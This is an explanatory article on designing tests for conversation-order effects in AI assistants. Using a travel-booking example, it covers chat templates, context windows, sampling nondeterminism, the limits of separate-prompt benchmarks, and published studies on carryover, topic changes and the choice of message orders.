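# Testing AI assistants whose behaviour depends on the order of a conversation

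## How a conversation reaches the model, and what it carries forward

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program built around a large language model. The model takes in text and produces a continuation, which the assistant shows to the user as a reply. Each reply depends on what came before it in the conversation, so the same messages in a different order can lead to a different answer. Most published tests of these systems ask each question in a fresh conversation, so they can't measure the effect of order. Testers who want to measure it have to run whole conversations, and to design those they need to know what text reaches the model each time the user sends a message.

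A customer sends a travel agency's AI assistant three messages. One gives her budget of 600 euros for a week's hotel, and another gives her destination as Lisbon. The last asks which hotel she should book. She could give the budget and destination in either order, and a human travel agent would normally recommend the same hotel. A *turn* is one user message together with the assistant's reply, so this conversation has three turns.

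### The text at each turn

A model receives a chat as a single document. *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide to a widely used software library for running language models, explains that the software converts the list of messages into one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Special tokens mark where each message starts and whose it is. For many models, the last marker opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

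A *system prompt* usually comes before the customer's first message. It is a set of instructions written by the company running the assistant, and users do not normally see it. The travel agency's might tell the model to offer only hotels in the agency's catalogue. OpenAI's guide to the "harmony" format of its gpt-oss models divides this material into a system message, which holds settings such as the current date, and a developer message, which holds what most people mean by the system prompt. When instructions conflict, the guide ranks the developer above the user and the user above the assistant's own earlier text. The customer's 600 euros is therefore meant to override any price range the model suggested a turn earlier.

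At the first turn, the model receives the system prompt, the budget message and the marker that opens a reply. Suppose it suggests three inexpensive cities, none of them Lisbon. The customer then types only that she wants to go to Lisbon, but the model receives the system prompt and budget message again, followed by its own list of cities and the new message. It replies with some hotels in Lisbon. At the third turn, she asks which one to book, and the model receives this short question after the instructions, the budget, the cities, the destination and the hotels. The *history* is the earlier messages and replies that the model reads before it answers.

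Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, and software differs in how it handles that text afterwards. In the harmony format, developers should normally drop the reasoning once the model has given its final answer. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for 2 + 2 and then for 9 / 2, and the second input contains both questions and the first answer but not the reasoning. If the model calls a tool, such as a hotel price search, the software instead passes the earlier reasoning back with the tool's output. For some of its hosted models, OpenAI also offers a setting that includes the available reasoning from all earlier turns in the next input. Two assistants may therefore receive different text even when their visible conversations are identical, so a tester should record how the software handles earlier reasoning.

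### What lasts from one turn to the next

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusted, and they hold what the model learned from its training data. They stay the same throughout a conversation, whatever the customer types about Lisbon. Anthropic's *Glossary* distinguishes the training data from the context window, which is the text a model can refer to while it writes, and likens the context window to a "working memory". Because the weights don't change, the first turn can affect the third only through the text in the context window, or through a store outside the model that adds text back to that window.

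Programmers who connect their own software to a model see this directly, because by default their software sends the full history with every request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes this interface as stateless, and OpenAI describes its own requests the same way. Both companies can also keep the conversation on their servers, so that the programmer sends only the new message (Anthropic's version, still in beta, deletes a conversation within an hour of its last use). The model still needs the earlier text as input, and OpenAI bills for all of it at every turn, even when the request contains only a reference to the previous response.

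Because the history is ordinary text, whoever sends the request can change it. Anthropic tells developers who want to continue a conversation to add the model's reply to the history unchanged, but it also allows "synthetic" assistant messages, which the developer writes instead of the model. This makes testing easier, because a tester can place the same invented reply in two conversations, or change one old reply and keep the rest of the history the same.

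The context window has a maximum size, and when a long conversation approaches it, many applications drop the oldest turns or replace them with a summary. Some assistants also save notes about a user, usually called memories, and insert them into later conversations. Tools can make changes that last outside the conversation's text. If the assistant reserves a room at the second turn, the reservation still exists at the third, whether or not the history mentions it. Here, *state* means everything from earlier interaction that can affect the next reply, including the history, stored memories, summaries, and files or records that tools have changed. In a short chat without tools or memory, state and history are nearly the same.

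On several recent Claude models, a developer can add a system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the original system prompt. A tester who compares two orders of the customer's messages has to keep any such system message in the same place in both, and should also keep the date the same if the system message includes one.

### The model's replies as input

*Carryover* is the influence of one turn on the replies to later turns. Assistants would be close to useless without it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a joke and then writes "Explain why this is funny", which makes no sense unless the joke is still in the input. But carryover can also do damage. Suppose the travel assistant assumes that the 600 euros must cover flights as well as the hotel, and states this in its first reply. The customer never said so, and she may not notice. The assumption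 stays in the history, in the same plain prose as the facts she did supply, and the model reads it again before each later answer.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, start from the fact that an assistant's response is the output of one turn and part of the input to the next. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, adds that the user's next message also responds to that reply, and the model's next reply depends on both, so the turns of a conversation are not independent. If the assistant's first reply asks whether the budget includes flights, a real customer will probably answer that question instead of sending the message about Lisbon that the tester had planned. Fixing the user's messages in advance makes two conversations easier to compare, but the test then leaves out how people would have reacted.

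### Sampling, temperature and repeated runs

A model generates a reply one token at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts those scores into probabilities and picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw. This is called sampling. The software then adds the chosen token to the input and repeats the procedure for the next one.

*Temperature* is the setting that controls how far the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

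pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. With three candidate tokens scoring 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first to 87% and leaves the third with less than 2%. Raising it to 2 narrows the gap, to 51% against 19%. NYU's *Effect of Temperature* illustrates this with a model that has to complete a sentence about the sun shining and the sky. At a low temperature the answer is almost certainly "blue", while at 2.0 the possible answers include "a really peculiar shade of chartreuse today". The formula has no value at exactly 0, where software by convention always takes the token with the highest score.

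Even at a temperature of 0, a model often gives different replies to the same input, as Anthropic warns in its reference entry for the setting. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, but it returns 0.1 if it does the subtraction before adding 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware divides up the sums, and so the order of the additions. The server would repeat its result exactly if given the same batch, but the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the tester neither controls nor sees.

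The resulting differences in score are usually tiny and matter mainly when two tokens are almost tied. If rounding changes the chosen token from "The" to "For", the rest of the sentence continues from a different word. The whole reply may change, and since that reply goes into the history, later turns can change too. *Run-to-run variation* means differences between repeated runs of the same conversation script in the same order. It tends to have more opportunity to grow in a conversation than in a single reply.

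Testers cannot choose the temperature with some models. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, states that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports the temperature setting and that the service will ignore it. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error message that allows only the default value of 1. A silently ignored setting is more troublesome than an error, because a tester may report results "at temperature 0" that came from ordinary random sampling.

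### What counts as an order effect

An *order effect* is a difference in behaviour caused by giving the same inputs in a different order. In the booking example, the two orders produce the following inputs.

| Turn | Budget first | Destination first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt, budget | System prompt, destination |
| 2 | System prompt, budget, reply, destination | System prompt, destination, reply, budget |
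| 3 | System prompt, budget, reply, destination, reply, question | System prompt, destination, reply, budget, reply, question |

By the third turn the customer has supplied the same information in both columns, but the inputs still differ in the order of her two messages and in the replies between them. The model may list cheap cities if it receives the budget first. If it receives "Lisbon" first, with no price limit, it may list three well-known hotels at 900 euros or more, and those hotels are then in the input when it has to recommend one.

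It helps to write this down. Let S be the system prompt, A the budget message, B the destination message and C the final question, with r₁ and r₂ for the two replies in between. The probability of a particular final answer y in the budget-first order is

P(y | A, B, C) = Σ p(r₁ | S, A) × p(r₂ | S, A, r₁, B) × p(y | S, A, r₁, B, r₂, C)

where the sum runs over every pair of replies the model might have given along the way. Swapping A and B gives P(y | B, A, C), and there is an order effect if the two distributions differ. A tester will usually care about one feature of the answer. If that feature is whether the recommended hotel costs more than 600 euros, the size of the order effect is the rate of over-budget recommendations in one order minus the rate in the other.

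An order effect on the final answer requires carryover, but carryover can occur without an order effect. For example, an assistant that recommends the same Lisbon hotel under 600 euros whichever of the two earlier messages came first has used both messages, but their order made no difference.

The length of a conversation can produce an effect that looks like an effect of order. If the customer spends forty turns on restaurants and the assistant then overlooks her budget, the amount of text may be to blame, and the assistant might have overlooked the budget wherever she mentioned it. Reordering the customer's messages keeps their total length the same, but the assistant's replies can still be longer in one order than in the other. Li and colleagues separate the content of old replies from their length by replacing each reply with the single word "Acknowledged" and, in another version, repeating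 that word until it matches the original reply's word count. If the two versions give the same result, shortening the history is unlikely to explain any change from the original conversation. The control is good but imperfect, because it matches words rather than tokens and a page of "Acknowledged" is itself odd text. It should not try to remove differences in distance. Moving the budget message necessarily changes how far it is from the final question, and if the model gives more weight to recent text, this is one of the ways order has its effect.

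Wording is easier to control, but also easier to change by accident. "My budget is 600 euros" and "Try to keep it under 600" may get different answers even in the same position. Testers who rearrange a conversation are tempted to smooth the transitions, for example by changing "I want to go to Lisbon" to "In that case, Lisbon", but the comparison then mixes a change in wording with the change in order. The messages have to be identical character for character in both orders. This rules out any message that refers to an earlier one with a phrase such as "the second one" or "there", because its meaning changes when it moves.

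Results can also differ by chance. Suppose an assistant recommends an over-budget hotel in 20% of runs whichever message comes first, so order has no effect on this measure. A tester who runs each order once will still get an over-budget hotel in one conversation but not the other 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), and could easily mistake that difference for an order effect. Only repeated runs of each order can show how much the answers vary when the script stays the same.

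## What a score over separate prompts leaves out

A *separate-prompt benchmark* is the usual kind of test, which puts each item in a fresh conversation and averages the scores.

Write s(x|h) for the expected score on input x after history h, meaning the average over many runs. If graders mark each answer right or wrong, s(x|h) is the probability of a right answer. An item in a fresh conversation has an empty history, written ∅, so a benchmark with n items estimates

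(1/n) × Σ s(xᵢ|∅)

People who use an assistant mostly care about something else. Let q(x,h) be the share of all their messages in which input x arrives after history h. The average score in use is then

Σ q(x,h) × s(x|h)

where the sum runs over every combination of input and history that occurs. If q(x) is the share of messages with input x, whatever came before, the average in use minus the benchmark's average is

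Σ q(x,h) × [s(x|h) − s(x|∅)] + [Σ q(x) × s(x|∅) − (1/n) × Σ s(xᵢ|∅)]

The bracketed term at the end depends on the choice of questions, and designers can shrink it by picking questions closer to those people really ask. The sum before it depends on the conversation's history, so better questions cannot reveal it if every item starts a fresh conversation. Some messages, such as the travel customer's question about which hotel to book, also make poor benchmark items because they mean little on their own.

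### Two assistants with the same score

Suppose a travel agency is choosing between two assistants, and its customers ask two questions about the same hotel. Question A is what three nights would cost in total, and question B is whether a booking can be cancelled for free. Each question makes sense without the other. Both assistants answer each question correctly 80% of the time in a fresh conversation. The agency then tests each assistant in two-turn conversations, some with A first and others with B first.

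| | A first | then B | B first | then A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Assistant 2 | 80% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

Assistant 2 might behave like this for ordinary reasons. If it answers A by quoting the cheapest rate, it may then describe only that rate's cancellation terms when the customer asks B. If it answers B first, it may list every rate with its conditions, which makes the total easy to work out.

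The separate-prompt score is 80% for both assistants. Testing them in conversations also gives 80% for both if the agency averages over the two orders, because Assistant 2's scores of 60% and 100% average to 80%. Only results reported separately for each order show the difference, which could matter a great deal in use. If nine in ten customers ask about the price first, Assistant 2 gets the second question right 64% of the time (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 100%), while Assistant 1 stays at 80%.

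### Steady averages and unsteady answers

The figures for the two assistants are invented, but a real model's average score can also stay steady while its individual answers change. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested whether meaningless text placed before a question changes the answer. They took up to 500 questions from each of two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, and two that need a written answer, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA Verified. The meaningless text was a user message containing 10,000 tokens of random letter strings. Eight models each answered every question 20 times with no extra text and 20 times with it, twice after each of ten such messages.

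For each question, the change Δᵢ is the share of correct answers with the extra text minus the share without it, or the average of s(xᵢ|h) over the ten histories minus s(xᵢ|∅). The average of Δᵢ over all questions is the change in the benchmark score. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the absolute values |Δᵢ|, so that gains and losses could not cancel out, and called the result instability. Worst-tail degradation is the average drop among the 10% of questions with the largest drops.

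Both measures would be above zero even if the extra text had no effect, because 20 answers are a small sample and the worst tenth will include questions that landed there by chance. To correct for this, the researchers resampled the answers given without extra text, simulated an experiment with no real effect, and subtracted the simulated values from the measured ones. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, the correction cut worst-tail degradation from 30.7 points to 19.7. The table below gives the corrected MMLU-Pro results, with accuracy in per cent and the other columns in percentage points.

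| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Average change | Instability | Drop in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
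| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case. A tester who compared only its two averages would conclude that the extra text had no effect, but accuracy fell by about 20 points on the worst-hit tenth of questions, and gains on other questions offset the loss. The study's most extreme results are less clear examples because the averages also changed. Instability was highest for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA, at 13.6 points, but a tester would have noticed the average rise by 8.5 points. The largest worst-tail drop was 53.2 points, for Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, where the average fell by 3 points.

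A tester cannot solve the problem by keeping a list of fragile questions. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Questions on which a model was already unsure were somewhat more likely to change, but its uncertainty did not predict whether the change would help or hurt.

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with something closer to a real conversation than random letters, by having the model first answer 20 other questions from the same benchmark. Of the four kinds of irrelevant text they tried, this one produced the highest instability on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. They did not compare two orders of the same messages, but this version comes close to testing order, because moving a question from the start of such a conversation to the end gives it 20 earlier turns instead of none.

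The figures in the table probably overstate the problem for assistants that reason before they reply, because they all come from models with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. When the researchers prompted GPT-4.1 to work step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 points to 1.3, and the drop in its worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4. A low level of reasoning also sharply reduced both measures for GPT-5.4. Raising reasoning from medium to high did not further reduce the drop in the worst tenth for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, and performance on some questions still fell sharply.

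### Requests that build up over several turns

Real histories also contain information the user wants the assistant to use. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) measured how people spread their requests over a conversation, using 670 English conversations from a private commercial collection and 7,463 from PRISM, a public dataset of recruited participants talking to various models. Tannenbaum counted the distinct words in each user's messages, leaving out common ones such as "the". In 30.1% of the commercial conversations and 48.7% of the PRISM ones, no single message contained more than half of these words. A benchmark item copied from one message in such a conversation would therefore leave out at least half of them.

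The final message of a commercial conversation contained a median of 35.6% of the user's vocabulary. A random draw of the same number of words would have contained 34.4%, so the share is largely a consequence of short messages. The word counts show that one message holds only part of the text, but they don't show that the missing part matters.

Tannenbaum also measured how often the final message leaves out information the user gave earlier, using keyword rules for nine kinds of information, including budget, location, time and corrections to something said earlier. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the PRISM ones, the user gave at least one kind earlier and did not repeat it in the final message. The final message also introduced a new kind in 17.9% of the commercial conversations and 19.3% of the PRISM ones, so it often updates the request. The keyword rules are crude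 and don't show whether a budget given in the second turn still applies at the sixth.

Tannenbaum did not rerun any answers for that study, but did in a follow-up, *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026). GPT-5.4 mini answered the final message of 180 conversations from the same two sources, once after the whole conversation, once with no history, and once after a summary of at most 160 words. GPT-5.5 judged whether the answers differed in a way that could change what the user does, for example by recommending another product or breaking a stated limit. Differences in style or detail did not count. The answers with the whole history and with none differed in this way in 44.7% of cases (95% confidence interval 33.8% to 56.1%), weighted to match the sizes of the two sources.

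The summary brought average satisfaction almost level with the full history, at 3.78 against 3.80 on a scale from 0 to 4. As with the random letters, answers differed despite nearly equal averages, with 30.8% still materially different from those given after the whole conversation.

The model produced only one answer in each condition, so it is hard to say how much of the 44.7% and the 30.8% comes from conversation history. Two runs of the same full conversation would also have differed sometimes, and Tannenbaum did not measure how often. The 13.9-point gap between the two rates is stronger evidence, because run-to-run variation affects both. The commercial conversations are private, so outsiders can check only the PRISM part of either study.

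### Why a multi-turn benchmark can have the same fault

Even a benchmark made of whole conversations won't solve the problem if a model can do just as well on the later turns without the earlier ones.

An example from early 2025, with a model that was already old, concerns MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark of two-turn conversations. Han (2025), in *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo either all the instructions so far or only the latest one. On the second turn, the model scored 7.81 with all of them and 7.80 with only the latest. (The first-turn score was 8.08 both times, as it had to be, since there was nothing to remove.)

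Han took this to suggest that the model treats each instruction independently. Comparing two averages can't establish that, because improvements in some answers may have cancelled out declines in others, as they did for GPT-4.1. But the result does count against the benchmark, because a score that stays the same when the history is removed can't show how well a model uses history. The result is dated and covers only one model, but the check takes little effort, and a tester can repeat it with a current model before relying on any multi-turn benchmark.

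Han's own benchmark, MultiTurnInstruct, has about 1,100 conversations in which later turns do depend on earlier ones. In one type, the user states a diet at the start and later asks for a recipe from a list. In another, the user asks the model to keep something private and then has it write an email. *TurnWise* (2026) isolates the effect of the conversation by comparing a model's replies in multi-turn conversations with its replies to equivalent single-turn prompts. If the multi-turn replies win fewer than half of these comparisons, the model does worse in conversation than its ability at the task would predict.

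Even a benchmark whose turns depend on each other can't detect order effects if it runs each conversation in only one order, because it measures s(B|A) and never s(A|B). Assistant 2 would score 60% on its second question if the designers had written A first and 100% if they had written B first, but nobody could tell from either score alone that order affected it.

### Where separate prompts are enough

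Separate prompts are popular for good reasons. A benchmark of 500 items needs 500 requests per run, whereas testing every ordered pair of those items would need 249,500 conversations. Separate prompts also give every model exactly the same input. In a conversation, two models soon have different histories, unless the tester inserts fixed replies that neither model wrote. Testers also have to choose the histories, and different choices may produce different results from the same model. The statistics are simpler too, since separate items don't have the dependence between turns that Schessl described.

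For some uses, s(x|∅) is the right quantity. There is no history when a company has a model sort incoming emails, each in its own request, or when a user sends the first message of a conversation.

Many later messages in a conversation need little of its history. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied 350 real conversations of five to ten turns and found that 36.4% of user messages could be answered from the current message alone. They also had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer with different amounts of history. Three of the four answered about as well with only the previous user message and reply as with the full history. All four did clearly worse with no history.

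As the random letters showed, the history can change the answer to a message that needs nothing from it. This influence can also be harmful in ordinary chats. Huang and colleagues had another model check 729 replies by GPT-5.2, and it found that 14.3% of them wrongly included material from earlier replies. In one example, the user asks for a different method of analysis, and the new code fails because it keeps a setting from the old method. An early study, *LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024), had already found that many of the switches between tasks in a conversation lowered performance on the new task.

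Buyers who only want to know which model is best can tolerate some loss of accuracy if it affects all models about equally. Evidence on whether it does is mixed. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) gave six models of the GPT-4o generation the same GPQA questions with no history and after up to 64,000 tokens of earlier conversation. When the earlier text was unrelated chat, accuracy fell but the models' ranking held.

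The ranking changed when the task instructions appeared only at the top, followed by a long series of questions on other subjects. Gemini Flash dropped from 47.6% to 12.8% and from third place to last, while Claude Haiku rose from last to third. Much of the loss came from answers in a format the automatic scoring could not read, and the original ranking returned when the researchers repeated the instructions just before the final question. The models are old, but the example shows that a ranking from separate prompts can depend on the instructions being close to the question, as they always are in a fresh conversation.

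In a more recent safety benchmark, *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), single-turn and multi-turn scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, but one model ranked third on single requests and eighth in conversations.

Separate prompts are enough where s(x|h) barely varies with h, but how much it varies depends on the model. In *CAPE* (2025), four models answered a personality questionnaire with the questions in different orders. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo kept stable profiles, while the profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted considerably. A tester who had checked only the GPT models would have been wrong to expect the same stability from the other two. All four models are now old, and the test measured answers about personality rather than accuracy.

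The condition can be made exact. Suppose that for every item and every history of interest, s(x|h) lies within ε of s(x|∅). Then for any two histories h₁ and h₂,

|s(x|h₁) − s(x|h₂)| ≤ |s(x|h₁) − s(x|∅)| + |s(x|∅) − s(x|h₂)| ≤ 2ε

If ε is 1 percentage point, no reordering can change the expected score on any item by more than 2 points, and a separate-prompt score describes the assistant well. For Assistant 2, ε is 20 points. The limit has to hold for each item, because large changes in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero, and testers can check this only by running conversations. A tester who finds little variation in a sample of realistic conversations can reasonably use separate prompts for routine checks, but should run a new sample when the model or the software that assembles its history changes.

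## Deciding where order should matter, and which orders to run

Some order effects are correct behaviour. If the travel customer sends "My limit is 600 euros" and later "My limit is 800 euros", the assistant should consider hotels up to 800 euros. If she sends the same messages in the opposite order, it should consider only those up to 600. A tester therefore needs to write down how swapping two messages should change the assistant's behaviour before running any tests. Testers who decide this after seeing the results can easily explain away a fault or report correct behaviour as a fault.

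### What should happen when two messages change places

The pairs below could all come from the travel agency's conversations. Each message keeps the same wording in both orders, and the customer ends by asking the assistant to choose or book a hotel.

| Two messages | Effect of reversing them | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "My limit is 600 euros." / "My limit is 800 euros." | Should change the limit | The later figure replaces the earlier one |
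| "You can give the hotel my phone number." / "Don't give the hotel my phone number." | Should change what the assistant shares | The later message grants or withdraws consent |
| "Tell me about the Hotel Aurora." / "Tell me about the Hotel Miramar." | Should change what "Book it" means | "It" normally refers to the hotel she mentioned last |
| "My limit is 600 euros." / "I want to go to Lisbon." | Should not change the choice of hotel | Neither fact alters the other |
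| "I need step-free access." / "What's the Portuguese for 'thank you'?" | Should not change the choice of hotel | The question has nothing to do with the booking |
| "I'd like a sea view." / "I'd like to be near the station." | Disputed | She may have put the more important wish first |
| "I'd like somewhere quiet." / "I'd like to be near the nightlife." | Disputed | She may have changed her mind, or may want both |

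The company can settle some disputed cases in the system prompt, for example by telling the assistant to use the customer's latest preference when two conflict. For the rest, a tester can ask several people what they would expect. If they disagree, it's better to report the order effect separately than to count it as a fault. The assistant can also avoid the problem by asking the customer which preference matters more, since that would be a good reply in either order.

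### Why the order of plain facts should not matter

Probability theory gives a precise reason to expect the same answer in any order when the messages are plain facts. Suppose the customer has found a cheap holiday flat online and wants to know whether the listing is a scam. Suppose also that 10% of such listings are fraudulent. She says the owner wants a bank transfer, which is six times as common with fraudulent listings as with genuine ones. She also says the photographs match the street, which is half as common with fraudulent listings as with genuine ones. The numbers 6 and 0.5 are called likelihood ratios.

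Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, the probability that the listing is fraudulent divided by the probability that it is genuine. They start at 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and each fact multiplies them by its likelihood ratio:

1/9 × 6 × 0.5 = 1/9 × 0.5 × 6 = 1/3

Odds of 1/3 are a probability of 0.25, whichever fact comes first.

| | At the start | After one fact | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer first | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
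| Photographs first | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The result doesn't require the two facts to be unrelated. If H is the hypothesis of fraud and E₁ and E₂ are the facts, then

P(E₁|H) × P(E₂|E₁,H) = P(E₁,E₂|H) = P(E₂|H) × P(E₁|E₂,H)

and the same holds for a genuine listing. If scammers who ask for bank transfers also tend to steal good photographs, the second fact's likelihood ratio depends on the first, but the product is still the same in both orders.

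The middle column shows that after one fact the probability is 0.40 in one order and 0.05 in the other. The assistant's first replies ought to differ, so a tester should compare only the answers it gives once it has both facts. By then, though, its first reply is in the history, and it may have told the customer to stay away in one conversation and to go ahead in the other. Bayes' rule doesn't justify a final answer that leans towards the assistant's own earlier advice. But the customer may need different final advice if the first reply changed something outside the text. For example, if she paid a deposit on the assistant's advice, her situation is different in the two conversations.

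A serious objection is that people choose what to mention first, and their choice can be evidence. Suppose that customers dealing with a fraudulent listing mention the bank transfer first 60% of the time, because the owner's insistence worried them, and customers dealing with a genuine one do so only 40% of the time. Hearing about the transfer first then multiplies the odds of fraud by another 1.5 (0.6/0.4), which raises the final probability of fraud from 0.25 to 0.33. Hearing about the photographs first multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6 and lowers the probability to 0.18. A perfect reasoner would therefore give different answers in the two orders, because they carry different information. The same may apply to a customer who mentions her budget first.

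In a test, the tester picks the order, so it reveals nothing about the listing, but the assistant can't know that. One remedy is to run the comparison twice, once with both conversations opening with a sentence such as "I'll paste in my notes in random order" and once without it. If the order effect disappears when the sentence is included, the assistant may have been treating order as a clue. If the effect remains, that defence of it is much weaker.

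### Does reasoning require order independence?

*The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. It calls order independence a "necessary requirement for reasoning" and says that a model should give the same response whatever the order of a query's content. Taken literally, this can't be right, because a model that met the requirement would treat "600, then 800" and "800, then 600" as the same instruction.

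Their experiments support a narrower claim. They reordered items within a single prompt, on tasks where order has no bearing on the answer. One task was to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases of each other. On 1,725 sentence pairs, swapping the sentences lowered GPT-4o's F1 score from 0.74 to 0.72 and left GPT-4o mini's at 0.67. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its reported cases that are true.) When the models had to pick which of two answers people preferred, swapping lowered F1 from 0.53 to 0.50 for GPT-4o and from 0.56 to 0.51 for GPT-4o mini. Both models are old, and the overall scores may hide larger changes in individual answers.

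The study's opening example is less convincing. The study asked GPT-4o mini whether a son who builds Lego castles or a daughter who designs Lego gardens is smarter, and the model picked whichever child came first in the list of options. The study ran each order only once, so the difference could be chance.

Even in a benchmark where order seems not to matter, it may matter for some questions. Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *RoToR*, point out that some questions in the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU have "None of the above" as their last option, which makes no sense anywhere else in the list. Guan and colleagues shuffled the options of all 14,042 questions in MMLU's test set, so part of any drop in accuracy may come from questions that no longer made sense. Yoon and colleagues handle both kinds of question by running the ordinary model and a version modified to ignore the order of the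 items, then taking the more confident answer, with a margin in favour of the ordinary model.

A more defensible requirement is that a model should give equivalent answers when two orders carry the same information. The tester still has to judge whether each pair of orders does.

### When the assistant should drop old context

Unrelated questions need care, because the assistant has to recognise that the subject has changed. *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on this. Each conversation joined the opening turns of one existing dialogue to the opening turns of another. At each user message, the model had to answer, say whether the message began a new topic or continued the old one, and list the earlier messages relevant to it. For the first message of the second dialogue, the correct list was empty. The *over-carry rate* is the share of topic changes at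 which the model listed at least one earlier message.

The dialogues came from two datasets, TopiOCQA (factual questions about Wikipedia articles) and MSC (friendly chat between people playing characters). In another version, the researchers added a cue such as "switching gears" to the first message on the new topic. The table shows over-carry rates in per cent.

| Model | Factual questions | Friendly chat | Friendly chat with cue |
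|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.1 | 95.7 | 92.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.2 | 94.5 | 92.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.6 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| Phi-4 | 0.2 | 24.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.6 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 2.9 | 20.3 | 9.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.6 | 10.9 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| o3 | 0.3 | 30.9 | 17.6 |

The last four are reasoning models, and on factual questions they rarely listed anything from the old topic. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The differences between columns are more useful to a tester, because they show that a model that handles a change of subject well in one kind of conversation may do much worse in another. For example, o3 almost never over-carried in one column but did so nearly a third of the time in another.

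A low rate isn't enough on its own, because a model could score zero by never listing an earlier message. Phi-4's rate was close to zero on factual questions, but its F1 score for spotting new topics was only 0.37. The study didn't measure how often models dropped context they needed, because nobody had marked which earlier messages were necessary. It also didn't grade the answers, and a model may list an old message as relevant and still answer well, or list nothing and still be influenced by the old text.

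The correct list at each join is also debatable. Sinha and colleagues treated every join as a complete break because the two halves came from different dialogues. But the model received one conversation with one user. If that user mentions her children and later asks about baking, a human listener might reasonably connect the two. This probably explains some of the high rates in friendly chat, and those messages would then count as disputed cases.

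The researchers also moved the topic change to different points between the second and the twentieth user message. Most models' F1 scores for spotting the change fell as it came later. Part of the fall may be an artefact of the measure, because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to raise a false alarm. A model that catches 90% of topic changes and wrongly reports one on 5% of other messages has an F1 score of 0.86 if the conversation has four other messages and 0.62 if it has twenty. But the researchers also report that GPT-4o missed more of the late changes, which false alarms can't explain. It therefore makes sense to test an unrelated question both early and late in a conversation.

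### Choosing which orders to run

Once a tester knows what should happen, they can run every order if there are only a few inputs. There are n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) orders of n inputs, so four inputs have a manageable 24, but eight have 40,320 and ten have more than 3.6 million. Some orders will be invalid or redundant, but ruling them out may still leave too many. *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012) describes a test of a laptop that worked with several external devices. The test had eight steps, such as starting the computer, opening the application and connecting each device. About 7,000 of the 40,320 orders were valid and meaningfully different, which was still far too many for people connecting cables by hand.

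The alternative that needs the fewest conversations is to run one order and its reverse, such as ABCD and DCBA. With any number of inputs, each pair then appears in both orders. This is a good first check, but the result is hard to interpret because all six pairs in this example switch order at once. A difference between the two conversations could come from any of them, and two effects could cancel each other out. Also, B and C never come first or last, and A and D are always at opposite ends.

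A *Latin square* uses as many orders as there are inputs and puts each input in each position once, so no input is missing from the first or last position. The simplest way to make one is to keep moving the last letter to the front, which gives ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA. But A comes directly before B in every order except the one that starts with B, so a tester can't learn how the assistant handles B directly after C or D.

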